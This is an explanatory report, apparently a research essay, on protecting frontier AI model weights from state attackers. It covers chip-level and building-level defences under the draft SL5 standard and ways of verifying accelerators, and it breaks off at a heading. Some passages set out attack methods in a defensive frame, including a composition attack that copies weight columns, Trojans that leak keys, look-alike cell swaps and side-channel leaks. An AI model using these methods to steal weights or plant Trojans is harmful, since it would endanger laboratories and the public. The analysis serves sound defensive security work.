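In split manufacturing, an untrusted foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a trusted plant adds the upper layers. The foundry never sees the complete circuit, so an attacker there should find it harder to choose a target. Yang and colleagues warn that the attacker may be able to find the right wires anyway. The method would suit an accelerator especially poorly, because much of the chip is the same multiplier repeated thousands of times, which is easy to recognise without the upper wiring. The trusted plant would also have to align its wiring with extremely small features on a half-finished wafer.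 Few plants outside the leading foundries could do that, and a customer with access to one could have it make the whole chip instead.

Logic locking adds gates that keep the circuit from working correctly until the designer loads a secret key, after the chip has left the foundry. In 2015 researchers showed that, for many of the schemes then in use, an attacker could recover the key using the locked design and one working chip, which anyone can buy in the case of a commercial GPU.

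Das, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference*, propose a technique for AI accelerators that is related to logic locking. The designer replaces some critical circuitry with a small FPGA inside the chip and withholds its configuration from the foundry. They rate the technique as mature, with moderate hardware and speed overhead, but these ratings are qualitative rather than measured. They also assume that the FPGA is trustworthy, although a hostile foundry would make it too.

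Configurable logic is too slow and bulky for the main multipliers, so most of the accelerator would stay visible. An attacker could add a Trojan that copies weights from memory without understanding the hidden part. Hiding logic this way could still be worthwhile for a small block such as the root of trust, where the attacker would have to find a particular key or check.

### A second supplier

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for laboratories to buy critical components from several suppliers where feasible, and to use other safeguards where the market offers too little choice. The accelerator market offers too little choice because TSMC makes the leading chips of Nvidia, AMD and Google, so buying from more than one of them diversifies the design but not the manufacturer. Samsung and Intel are the main alternatives to TSMC, but moving a design to either takes years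 and a great deal of money.

A real second foundry would help mostly against sabotage. If a Trojan disabled every chip from one foundry, the laboratory could keep working with the rest. It could also run important calculations on both kinds of chip and compare the results, which would expose many corrupted answers but take about twice as much computing.

Using a second foundry could increase the risk that model weights are stolen. An attacker has to defeat both of two network encryptors placed in series, but accelerators can't offer that protection because each one handles unencrypted weights. If a laboratory loaded the same model onto chips from two foundries, an attacker could steal the weights by planting a Trojan at either foundry.

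## What would an accelerator designed for this adversary need, and what can the building do instead?

A laboratory has little choice of foundry, but it can ask chip designers for an accelerator with fewer points of attack and house its accelerators in a building that few people may enter. In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues call for both. They confine the most valuable models to Weight Enclaves, isolated networks containing only the machines and software that have to handle the weights. Each enclave occupies a single building and is part of a larger company network with no connection to the internet. The laboratory can build the enclave on its own, but changes to the GPU are up to Nvidia.

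### Six requirements for the chip

Version 0.1 of the standard, from March 2026, has six main hardware requirements for accelerators in an enclave.

| Requirement | What it is meant to stop | Nvidia's Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust with its own identity key | An impostor posing as a genuine accelerator | Present |
| Memory isolation that the accelerator controls | A hostile host reading the weights | Depends on the CPU's TEE |
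| Encrypted links between accelerators | Someone tapping a cable | Up to eight GPUs |
| Signed code only | Malicious firmware or programs | Firmware only |
| Attestation | Sending weights to an altered accelerator | Present, but not tied to one virtual machine |
| Tamper protection wherever data are unencrypted | Someone opening the package | Outside Nvidia's threat model |

Most of these features already exist in some form. The standard's main change is to give the accelerator control of them, so the host can't override it even with full administrator rights.

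Start-up and attestation would work much as they do on Nvidia's GPUs. Accelerators that work together would also verify each other without relying on the host. When encrypted weights arrive, the accelerator would withdraw the host's access to the destination memory before decrypting them. When data leaves, it would finish encrypting the data before restoring that access. If these steps overlapped even briefly, a hostile host could copy the unencrypted data.

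Firmware has its own requirements because it implements most of the other protections. An attacker who replaced it could switch off isolation, attestation and encryption together.

The tamper requirement departs furthest from normal practice, which concentrates physical protection on the small block that holds the keys. Thiergart and colleagues leave the choice of mechanism to each organisation's risk assessment. This is understandable because nobody has shown an enclosure that would work, but it means a vendor could claim to meet the requirement with a fairly weak sensor. The standard also specifies functions but no level of strength for the other five requirements.

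### Permitted operations that add up to a theft

An accelerator that runs only signed programs could still leak the weights, because the host usually chooses which programs to run, in what order and on what data. In a composition attack, the host arranges individually permitted operations so that together they copy protected data out.

For example, a layer of a neural network multiplies a table of weights, W, by a list of inputs, x. The accelerator has to permit this multiplication and also has to permit sending a final result to the host. If x is 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else, the product Wx is the first column of W. Normally that product would go to the next layer, but a host that could schedule the "send result" step immediately after the multiplication would receive the column instead. It could get the other columns the same way.

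Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible answers. One comes from Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design named after Huawei's Ascend accelerators, which treats the CPU as untrusted. The accelerator's firmware checks that tasks run in an approved sequence. In the example above, it would block any transfer to the host straight after the first layer. A laboratory could not add this check to a GPU itself, because only the manufacturer can sign new firmware.

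The other answer is to permit fewer and larger programs. A program that runs on an accelerator is called a kernel, and a model normally uses many small ones, each leaving its results in memory for the next. A fused kernel performs several of these steps as a single program, so the host can't insert anything between them. Someone then has to verify that the remaining kernels leak nothing, alone or in combination. Fusing makes that job much smaller, because two kernels can form only 32 sequences of five, compared with 3.2 million for twenty kernels.

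According to Thiergart and colleagues, fused kernels avoid involving the chip vendor but may be harder for the laboratory to implement. This seems a little optimistic for current Nvidia GPUs, which would still accept other programs, so something outside the GPU would have to block unapproved ones. That would probably be the confidential virtual machine, which an attacker who defeats the CPU also controls.

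Both answers suit inference, the running of a finished model, better than research. Each new training method brings a new sequence or kernel that someone has to check. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, is especially awkward because its purpose is to read out intermediate results. The standard lists the feasibility of these defences for training, inference and interpretability as an open question.

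### The price of encrypted memory

The standard does not explicitly require accelerators to encrypt their HBM, but doing so would make the tamper requirement much easier to meet. Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeDA*, simulated ways to reduce the cost of protecting an accelerator's external memory. Most such designs encrypt each block of data like this:

C = P ⊕ AES_K(address, version)

P is the original data, and ⊕ combines it bit by bit with a random-looking pad to produce C, the encrypted version. AES generates the pad from the key K, the block's address and a version number that rises with every write. The same value written twice to the same address therefore encrypts differently each time, which would defeat the dictionary that *TEE.fail* built against Intel's and AMD's processors. The chip can also compute the pad while it waits for the data, so decryption adds little delay.

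The volume of data makes memory encryption difficult. To keep up with an H100's HBM, the chip would need about 125 AES engines, each finishing a 16-byte block on every cycle of a 1.5 GHz clock.

Detecting altered data adds its own overhead. A typical scheme stores an 8-byte check code with every 64 bytes of data, which adds 12.5% to memory traffic. An accelerator limited by memory bandwidth, as is common when a language model generates text, would lose about 11% of its output. Xuan and colleagues combine the codes for each layer of a neural network into one, which is small enough to keep on the chip. They report that this reduces the performance overhead by about 12%.

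*SeDA*'s method of reducing encryption hardware looks less suitable for this adversary. The design uses one AES engine instead of many, and makes the extra pads by combining that engine's output with fixed numbers derived from the key. In the basic version those numbers are the same for every block of memory, so the pads within a block always differ in the same way. An attacker who worked out the differences from one predictable block could reuse them in every other block. A chip meant to resist a state should probably have the extra engines.

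The simulated server chip, modelled on Google's first TPU, had a memory bandwidth of 20 gigabytes a second, 150 times less than an H100's. Xuan and colleagues assume that nobody can observe what happens inside the chip, and they exclude leaks through power use and electromagnetic emissions. Their figures are evidence about the overhead of memory protection, but they don't show that a large accelerator with that protection would withstand a laboratory attack.

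### A module that never gives the weights back

The tamper-proof weight module on the priority list compiled by Gekker and colleagues would be a more radical change. A module that only stored the weights would have to send them to an ordinary accelerator, so the stronger version would also do the computation inside the same sealed boundary. A bank's security module similarly uses its keys on request but should have no command that outputs them. The encrypted weights would enter once, and after that the module would accept only prompts and output only answers.

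Such a module could avoid much of what makes a GPU hard to secure. The host would never handle the weights, the links between accelerators would stay inside the boundary, and the module would not need to accept arbitrary programs.

The module would be large, though. A one-terabyte model needs the HBM of 13 H100s, which together use about 9 kilowatts, so the module would be closer to a sealed rack, which is hard to cool and repair. Its designers would also have to guess what kinds of models AI laboratories will use in several years. Making the module flexible enough to avoid that guess would bring back some of the general-purpose features they wanted to remove. Training would be even harder to support, because both the weights and the code keep changing.

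### A data centre with fixed software

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) applies similar thinking to a whole facility. It proposes purpose-built SL5 data centres that run finished models and are strictly partitioned into compartments with only a few defined connections, so that an intruder in one does not automatically reach the next. It also proposes using mathematical proofs to check the protocols that compartments use to communicate.

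Some of the connections would be data diodes, which pass information in only one direction. A simple one is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A facility could receive prompts through one diode and send answers through another. Malicious input might still corrupt the machine that reads it, but that machine could not send data back by the same route. Any stolen data would have to leave with the answers, so the owner can concentrate the checks there. But a sender gets no confirmation that its message has arrived, so the system has to tolerate or correct lost data.

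RAND's "concept-to-circuit" design method favours minimal, purpose-built features, and formal methods (mathematical proof that a design meets its specification) for the components that need the most assurance. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) shows more clearly how a designer might remove unneeded features. Comer works at RAND. The slides describe a design exercise for an AI data centre facing a state attacker. Comer and Young began with the losses that the owner could not accept, before considering particular threats. They then listed the steps the data centre had to perform, removed every step and feature it could do without, and limited what each remaining controller could do.

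The result was a facility with fixed software, no networking and few people on site. It accepts only restricted physical inputs and may be unavailable at times, so users have to tolerate delays. Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

That conclusion is awkward for the draft standard, which consists of additions to an existing US government catalogue of security controls. Thiergart and colleagues chose that format because high-security organisations already use the catalogue. But the standard and RAND's facilities are meant to protect different work. The standard is mainly for a laboratory that is automating its own research and constantly changing its code. RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access make its facilities unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency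 response and pilot projects.

An intelligence agency could plausibly keep a model in such a building. But the laboratory could not have trained the model there, so the same weights would have existed somewhere less protected, and probably still would. An inference data centre protects its own copy very well, but this is of limited use if a thief can steal another from the developer.

RAND also states that these facilities can be built today with proven technologies. That seems fair for diodes and partitions, but RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so the complete facility is still a proposal.

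### The case for guarding the building

The laboratory may not need a more secure chip. Attacks that use interposers, probes or opened packages all require someone to touch the accelerator or get very close to it. If nobody hostile can get into the room, those attacks fail, and the laboratory can keep using the fastest commercial accelerators.

Governments have far more experience with secure rooms than anyone has with tamper-proof GPUs. The standard borrows from the US rules for rooms that hold sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Staff enter through interlocking double doors, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is out in the open. Cables leaving the building run through hardened or alarmed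 conduit even when the traffic is encrypted, which is stricter than the usual government rule.

A building also protects every accelerator inside it, including those the laboratory bought years ago. The owner can inspect the walls and replace a faulty lock, but can't inspect or replace a transistor inside a chip. The cost of guarding each chip also falls as the site grows. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes data centres for frontier training as an unprecedented concentration of value, and a company with that much value at one site can afford many guards.

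Part of this argument is hard to rebut. A guarded room can now protect a hundred thousand large computers, whereas the best enclosure from earlier decades protected a single small one. Shielded racks block most of the emissions that would otherwise pass through the walls. An attacker who has broken in through software is still a threat, but the building can defend against that too.

### Ninety-three days

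The defence against an intruder who uses software is the standard's hardware cap on the rate of outgoing data. At 1 megabit a second, copying a one-terabyte model out of an enclave takes about 93 days.

| Cap on outgoing data | One-terabyte model | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kilobits a second | 25 years | 26 milliseconds |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 0.26 milliseconds |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 2.6 microseconds |
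| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 26 nanoseconds |

The cap works no matter how the attacker obtained the weights. The device that enforces it can be small and simple, which makes it much easier to inspect and guard than an accelerator.

A capped enclave can still do useful work because text takes little bandwidth. A language model's output consists of tokens, which are words or fragments of words that average about four characters in English. One megabit a second carries about 31,000 tokens a second, enough for 600 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens a second each. Thiergart and colleagues suggest fitting more work under the cap by removing the model's written-out reasoning from its answers, or by sending out only a high-level plan for an experiment and letting a less capable model outside the enclave carry it out.

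Ninety-three days is probably too short, though, since the attacker in RAND's definition has several years. For the theft of a terabyte to take five years, the cap would have to be about 50 kilobits a second, which would support only about 30 conversations at once. The laboratory could choose a looser cap if it expected the model to be out of date within a year, or if it trusted its monitoring to detect the theft.

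An attacker can steal the model faster if the laboratory keeps several copies of it. If the same model is in ten enclaves, each capped at 1 megabit a second, an attacker who has compromised all ten can take a different tenth from each and finish in nine days. The laboratory therefore has to set one limit for all the copies combined. The cap also depends on the model being much larger than the outputs people need from it. The standard acknowledges that laboratories would need other controls if that stopped being true, as it might for a small model that produces video.

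The restrictions affect training across several sites most. Enclaves are not allowed to connect directly to one another, and any transfer too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues speculatively suggest exchanging training updates this way every day. A courier who takes six hours to deliver a one-terabyte drive moves data at about 370 megabits a second, so the idea is more practical than it sounds. But a thief could move data just as fast with a drive in a coat pocket, so the cap's effectiveness depends on thorough searches at the door.

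### What gets past the fence

A Trojan arrives inside a crate that the guards have been told to let in. Once it is installed, the cap on outgoing data limits how fast it can send out the model, but does not prevent sabotage or the theft of a key. If the enclave ships an encrypted copy of the weights by courier, a Trojan that finds the key can send it out in less than a millisecond, and an accomplice who has copied the drive can then decrypt the weights. Using a new key for each shipment limits the loss to one shipment, but that shipment may contain the whole model.

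The remedies for Trojans are further up the supply chain. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US think tank IAPS, recommends that the US government discourage operators from buying components from China. This might remove some easy routes for inserting a Trojan, but an attacker could still insert one by compromising a design tool or recruiting an engineer in a friendly country.

Guards also have to admit staff, and a state may have recruited some of them. Suppose 50 people are allowed to enter an enclave and a state has an independent 1% chance of recruiting each of them. The state then has about a 40% chance of recruiting at least one person and a 9% chance of recruiting two or more. The standard's rule that two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights is therefore well worth having, but an insider attack would still not be a remote possibility. The standard also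 adds five levels of vetting, though Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting has inherent limits and that laboratories may need government help.

Nor would any practical cap hold back the know-how that concerns Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some of which fits in a few lines of code.

The building's protections also don't extend to chips outside it. The standard's isolated network covers development, training and use within the company, but a laboratory that sells access to its best model has to run a copy on machines that customers can reach, often in a cloud company's data centre. Feldman (2026) warns in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that a Chinese company could rent the server next door. Building rules can't help much if the laboratory doesn't own the building. If a customer runs the model on its own premises, it has complete physical control of the accelerator,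 and the chip has to protect the weights almost alone.

### Cost, speed and lead time

| Approach | Time needed | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded site with a bandwidth cap | Years for planning and construction | None on the chip, but slower work for researchers |
| RAND's inference data centre | Detailed design and prototyping, then construction | Fixed software and limited connectivity |
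| Accelerator with the six features | Perhaps one to four years for new designs | Perhaps 10% to 20% slower with encrypted and checked memory |
| Secure weight module | Probably longer, as it needs a new enclosure too | Depends on how specialised it is |

The times for the accelerator come from Petrie and Aarne's estimate for similar changes, and the 10% to 20% slowdown is a rough range based on their calculation and the extra memory traffic. Thiergart and colleagues give no costs. For example, 100,000 accelerators at $30,000 each cost $3 billion, so making them 10% to 20% slower would waste equipment worth $300 million to $600 million. A hundred extra guards at $150,000 a year each would cost $15 million a year. The site would also need about 1,400 shielded racks, at 72 accelerators per rack, which would probably cost far more than the guards.

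The site also slows researchers down, which is less visible. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because every program must first be tested and signed. The standard allows faster experiments on the wider isolated network, away from the weights. This arrangement could work well for a model that designs experiments and sends them elsewhere, but much less well for someone debugging a training run.

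Neither approach is quick. For comparison, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders, which RAND expects organisations to put in place within six to twelve months. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* aims for SL5 to be activated within three to six months of a decision, but this is possible only if the laboratory has already built the facility and bought suitable hardware, perhaps years before it knows whether it will need them.

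By Petrie and Aarne's estimate, a vendor that began changing its design in late 2026 would have a suitable accelerator between late 2027 and late 2030. The task force wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, so a laboratory that needs it by then should plan for the building to provide most of the security. It should still press vendors for better chips, because the building will do little to protect copies of its models that run elsewhere.

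## How can anyone verify that a chip has these properties?

A vendor of hardened accelerators makes three claims: the design is correct, the manufactured chips match the design, and the chips resist unpublished attacks. A buyer needs different evidence for each, because a mathematical proof about the design doesn't show what the foundry made, and a photograph of a correctly made chip doesn't show whether its keys leak through its power supply.

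### Proving that a design is right

Engineers mostly check designs by simulation, feeding a design many inputs and comparing the results with what they expected. Simulation finds ordinary mistakes well, but attackers look for cases that nobody tested. Formal verification can cover every case. An engineer writes a property as a precise statement, such as "the host can never read this memory while the lock is on", and a program tries to prove that the design always satisfies it or to find a sequence of events that violates it.

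Large circuits are hard to verify because a circuit with n bits of storage can be in up to 2ⁿ states. A block with 300 bits may have about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Verification tools handle this by reasoning about large groups of states together and ignoring logic that can't affect the property being checked. This works for an encryption engine or a memory lock, but not for a whole accelerator. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU has about 208 billion transistors, and nobody has written a complete formal statement of what all of them should do.

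Firmware is easier to verify because there is less of it. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that seL4, the small core of an operating system, matched its specification. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took about 20 person-years. Nvidia has written some of its security firmware in SPARK, a programming language whose tools can prove that a program is free of certain errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. This is much weaker than proving the firmware correct, but it removes a kind of bug that attackers often exploit.

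A proof also covers only what the mathematical model contains. Ruiloba Portilla (2025) notes in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* that anyone who obtains a chip's private key can forge its attestations. A proof that no command outputs the key doesn't rule out the key leaking through the supply current, because a model made of ones and zeros doesn't include that current.

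Designers can realistically aim to prove the root of trust, memory firewall and encryption engine correct, and test the rest of the accelerator conventionally. But a proven firewall doesn't protect memory if a debugging port elsewhere on the chip can bypass it. The proof therefore has to cover every path to the protected memory, which is manageable only if the designers force all traffic through a few points.

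### What AI has added

*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) surveys how language models now help engineers list what needs protection, describe threats, plan tests, write formal properties and suggest repairs. Hasan and colleagues consider test planning one of the most practical uses, because people can easily review the result. They warn that a property written by an AI is useful only if it runs correctly and constrains the design.

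Their case study used AI agents to analyse one module of NVDLA, a small accelerator whose design Nvidia has published. The module receives configuration requests and forwards them to the rest of the accelerator. The agents identified missing access control as a threat, wrote tests for it and ran them in simulation. The module forwarded 30 of 31 requests to working parts of the accelerator without checking whether the sender had permission. The other request went to an unused address.

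All 30 violations have the same cause. Each request consists of 32 bits of data, a 16-bit address and two control bits. Nothing in it identifies the sender, so the module had no way to check permission. Hasan and colleagues add that this is a weakness only if the surrounding system lets untrusted requests reach the module. The agents saved an engineer some work on a real design, but this was one module of a small chip.

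AI may eventually help more with proofs than with tests. A small, well-understood program can check a finished proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. If proofs became much easier to write, vendors could verify many more blocks. People would still have to decide what to prove, and the checker would accept a valid proof even if the property was accidentally too weak.

### Comparing a chip with its layout

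The most direct way to check the foundry's work is to open a chip, photograph its circuits and compare them with the layout file. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tried this on four chips. They could not add Trojans to existing chips, so one researcher changed the design files instead (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, 2023). Each file differed from its chip in ten places. The rest of the team, who did not know where the changes were, removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope and used software to compare every cell with the layout.

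| Process | Cells | Area photographed | Microscope time | Changes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours | 10 of 10 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours | 10 of 10 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 7 of 10 | 360 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can hide a row of cells. They expected a cleaner room, a better microscope and better software to help.

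Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images with better software, which compared the positions of vias, the small vertical connections in each cell, and found all 40 changes. But the changes in the original experiment were random, and a competent attacker would choose look-alike cells. In the 28-nanometre library, Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells with different functions and, by their measure, identical via patterns. Swapping two cells was enough for their backdoor in a 28-nanometre processor.

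Sharper images of the same layer may not distinguish such pairs. Images that reveal the doping might, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be costly across a whole chip. As a cheaper solution, they recommend that designers avoid cells that have a look-alike with a different function. They expect this to make the chip only slightly larger or slower. It would protect only against swapped cells, and someone would first have to analyse the cell library for the process used to make the accelerator.

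Size is also a problem. The H100's compute die measures 814 square millimetres. One microscope working at the pace of the 28-nanometre experiment would take about three and a half years to photograph all of it, and the H100's finer features would need higher magnification. Specialised microscopes are faster, and a rich organisation could use many of them. The experiment also produced about one false alarm per 4,000 cells. At that rate, a billion cells, probably a low figure for an H100, would produce about 245,000 false alarms. Checking each for one minute would take about two working years.

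Puschner and colleagues conclude that the method can scale to large chips if the images are good enough. That seems right for Nvidia or a government, but an AI laboratory would struggle to do it alone because it would also need Nvidia's layout file.

Comparing a chip with its layout file can't reveal a Trojan that someone put in the file itself, because the chip and the file will match. NSA warns in a 2023 guide that no comparison with a reference can expose such a change.

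### Inspection that leaves the chip working

X-rays can pass through a chip without damaging it. In X-ray ptychography, a narrow beam scans overlapping spots and a computer reconstructs the circuit from the scattered X-rays. Researchers in Switzerland used the method in 2017 to image part of an Intel processor at a resolution of 14.6 nanometres, and a 2024 experiment reached 4 nanometres. Both needed a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. The inspections were also destructive, because the samples were tiny pillars cut out of a chip.

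Infrared inspection requires only a suitable camera and lens, but it can't resolve details much smaller than half a micrometre. The average cell on the 28-nanometre chip is about 0.8 micrometres across, so it would appear as roughly one blurred dot. On a current accelerator, one dot would cover several cells. An infrared picture could therefore reveal an extra block of circuitry, but not that one cell had been swapped for another.

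A manufacturer can also compare each chip's power use or timing with that of a trusted chip. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST*, such measurements typically miss Trojans smaller than a thousandth or ten-thousandth of the design. A ten-thousandth of an H100 is 8 million transistors, while the Trojan that Becker and colleagues designed for a random-number generator altered 896 transistors.

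Apple designs the servers for Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI requests. Arcium's *Beyond Apple's Promises* quotes Apple as saying that it inventories the parts of each server and takes high-resolution images of them before sealing it. These checks could catch a component that someone had added or replaced on a circuit board, but not a change to a chip's transistors.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also sets a more ambitious requirement, that it must be possible to analyse every component that the security guarantees depend on. Arcium, which sells its own privacy technology, objects that most of the firmware's source code is still secret.

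An identity check is cheap enough to use on every chip. The NSA recommends comparing a chip's cryptographic identity with information from the manufacturer, not the distributor. This should expose a counterfeit from another factory, but it could miss a chip altered at the authorised factory, which could still have a genuine identity.

### How many chips to destroy

The most detailed inspection destroys the chip, so a buyer can use it only on a sample. For example, a laboratory that buys 100,000 accelerators might pick 300 at random for this inspection.

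| Altered chips in 100,000 | Chance that 300 tests include one | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 95% | About 300 |
| 100 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 10 | 3% | About 26,000 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 95,000 |

At $30,000 each, 300 accelerators cost $9 million. Destroying 26,000 to find one of ten altered chips would cost about $780 million and eliminate a quarter of the laboratory's computing power.

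The table's results are more encouraging for a Trojan in the foundry's masks, because every chip printed from them is altered. The laboratory or Nvidia therefore needs to examine only a few chips from each set of masks, but should do so very thoroughly. Sampling can easily miss a single crate that an attacker has intercepted, but that attacker usually has to change something larger, such as a component on the board. An ordinary X-ray of every unit has a reasonable chance of finding such a change.

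The hardest case is an attacker inside the foundry who uses a second set of masks for a single wafer. A wafer holds roughly 60 dies the size of an H100's, so a test sample of 300 chips would have about a 16% chance of including one from that wafer. A state could afford the extra masks, which would cost millions of dollars, but the attacker would also have to get those chips to the right customer.

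These figures hold only if the sample is random and the inspector recognises an altered chip. NSA's guide assumes that at least one person with a security clearance is working for the attacker and may interfere with the tests, so it calls for overlapping checks by different people. If the Trojan consists of look-alike cells, the inspector may miss it in every chip, however many are sampled.

### Why a leakage test can't show that nothing leaks

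Even a correct design, faithfully manufactured, can leak. The usual leakage test, of the kind that the *Kraken* team used on a graphics card, compares two sets of recordings, one with fixed data and one with random data. For each moment in the recordings, the tester calculates

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m is the average signal in each set, s its spread and n the number of recordings. By convention, a value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as evidence of a leak.

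A chip with a small leak can pass because the tester stopped too early. If the averages differ by a thousandth of the spread, the chip passes with a million recordings in each set, where t is about 0.7, but fails with a hundred million, where t is about 7. An attacker who owns a copy of the accelerator can keep recording for months after the test laboratory has finished.

The result also depends on where the tester puts the probe and what pattern they look for. This test compares averages, so it can miss leaks in a masked circuit that appear only in the spread of the signal or in a combination of several moments. A pass therefore means that this test found nothing with this equipment and this many recordings. It still gives a rough minimum for the effort an attacker using the same method would need.

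Penetration testers look for weaknesses more freely, attacking the chip as an adversary would, for instance by disturbing its start-up or probing its wires. Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, in *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* (2025), note that such testing depends heavily on the testers' expertise, particularly against new attacks. Automated tools may also miss new attacks. For example, the paper describes a tool that checks designs for weakness to fault injection, but the user has to specify the fault technique.

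Ten testers working for six months put in five person-years. An SL5 attacker can put in several thousand and starts with knowledge the testers lack. If the testers fail to break the chip, the owner learns only that it resisted five person-years of work by that team.

Better standards for such tests could be cost-effective. In the survey by Gekker and colleagues, specifications for top-tier security testing, matched to the abilities of particular adversaries, ranked second on that measure. The paper discloses that several of its contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells this kind of testing.

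Islam and colleagues also report that accelerators have no standard platform for security verification, and that existing tools focus on performance and general correctness. Without a standard platform, buyers can easily mistake a vendor's description for a test result. Islam and colleagues themselves list physical attacks among the threats that the H100 is built to withstand, but they describe no independent test, and Nvidia claims to stop only basic physical attacks.

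### What a certificate covers

Under FIPS 140-3, a private laboratory tests a cryptographic module against published requirements, and the US and Canadian governments validate the result. The vendor defines the module's boundary, which on an accelerator would probably enclose the root of trust or an encryption engine. The certificate could be accurate even if the model's weights were stored unencrypted in HBM, outside that boundary.

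Common Criteria, an international scheme, can cover a whole product. The vendor states which threats the product should resist, and a licensed laboratory examines whether it does. The scheme's seven assurance levels describe how rigorous the evidence is. That evidence covers only the threats the vendor lists, so a GPU could earn a high level without being evaluated against attackers who open the package. For smart-card chips, laboratories also rate attacks by the time, skill, equipment and inside knowledge they require.

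Even a demanding evaluation can miss a weakness. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, a side-channel attack on security chips made by Infineon. The duration of one step in the chips' signature calculation varied slightly with a secret number, and electromagnetic recordings revealed the variation. An attacker with physical access could use these recordings to recover a private key. According to Roche, the weakness had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels.

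The attack used a timing leak, a kind of flaw evaluators had known about for decades, and the chips were far smaller and simpler than a GPU. A certificate is good evidence that a product avoids many known mistakes, but weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who is years ahead of the evaluators.

### The NSA's hardware assurance levels

The US Department of Defense has its own assurance scheme for custom chips in military systems, which NSA and several military laboratories run through the Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC). The scheme defines hardware assurance as an "evidence-supported level of confidence" that a chip contains nothing unexpected that an adversary could use. The level of assurance a chip needs depends on how much harm its failure would cause.

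| Level | If the system fails | Attacks that the level addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reduced capability, but essential operations continue | Existing public techniques, one easy point of access, little investment |
| 2 | Grave harm, but backups can take over | Low-risk technology, harder access, a large team with varied skills |
| 3 | Extremely grave harm, possibly a threat to the government's existence | Any feasible technology, several difficult points of access, a national priority |

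Level 3 describes an attacker much like the one in SL5. NSA's guide to Level 3 for FPGAs lists ten threats and the measures to take against each. A defence programme reaches Level 3 by taking all the required measures. The level therefore shows which precautions the programme took, not how much effort it would take to defeat the chip.

NSA acknowledges in the guide that complete protection is sometimes impossible, and that JFAC can think of feasible attacks on every manufacturing countermeasure it considered. If an adversary has altered the FPGA at the design stage, the only measure the guide lists is to contact JFAC. The guide also does not cover threats to the confidentiality of the customer's design, which it leaves to encryption and anti-tamper measures. Level 3 mostly addresses whether a chip is what its designer intended, so an AI laboratory would need separate evidence that the chip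 keeps secrets.

A networked component must have at least as high a level as anything with which it shares a trusted relationship or an unfiltered connection. This rule would be very demanding in a data centre, because if an accelerator needed Level 3, so would the CPU that controls it, and probably the network card too.

No public guide yet applies Level 3 to a product like a GPU. In 2022 NSA listed guides for commercial off-the-shelf parts among those available or anticipated, but its list of published guidance includes none. The August 2026 guide for application-specific chips covers only Level 1, and the chip company Rambus describes it as the first of three planned reports. The guide's companion threat catalogue has 18 categories, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*.

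### What a pass from a secret test is worth

A government could test an accelerator with methods that it keeps classified and publish only the verdict. How much the buyer learns depends on how often the test misses a flaw. Let p be the buyer's estimate, before the test, that the chip is sound, and let m be the chance that a flawed chip passes. If sound chips always pass, the chance that a chip which has passed is sound is

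p / (p + (1 − p) × m)

If a buyer is 50% confident that a chip is sound before it is tested, and the test misses 5% of flawed chips, a pass raises that confidence to 95%. If the test misses half of them, confidence rises to 67%, and if it misses 90%, to only 53%. A buyer who can't see the test doesn't know which of these figures applies.

The buyer could learn something about m from the agency's verdicts alone, without knowing its method. An independent team could mix chips with known flaws among sound ones and submit them all to the agency, much as Puschner et al. hid changes from their own colleagues. If the agency caught 59 flaws out of 59, the buyer could be about 95% confident that the test missed fewer than 5% of flaws of that kind.

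The independent team can plant only flaws it knows about, so a blind trial can't measure how well a classified test finds flaws nobody outside the government knows about. The main reason to want a classified test is that it might find such flaws. An agency might also pass a chip with a weakness it wanted to keep for its own use. Unless the buyer can show that its accelerators match the ones the agency tested, the verdict may not apply to them.

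### Acceptance tests under the draft SL5 standard

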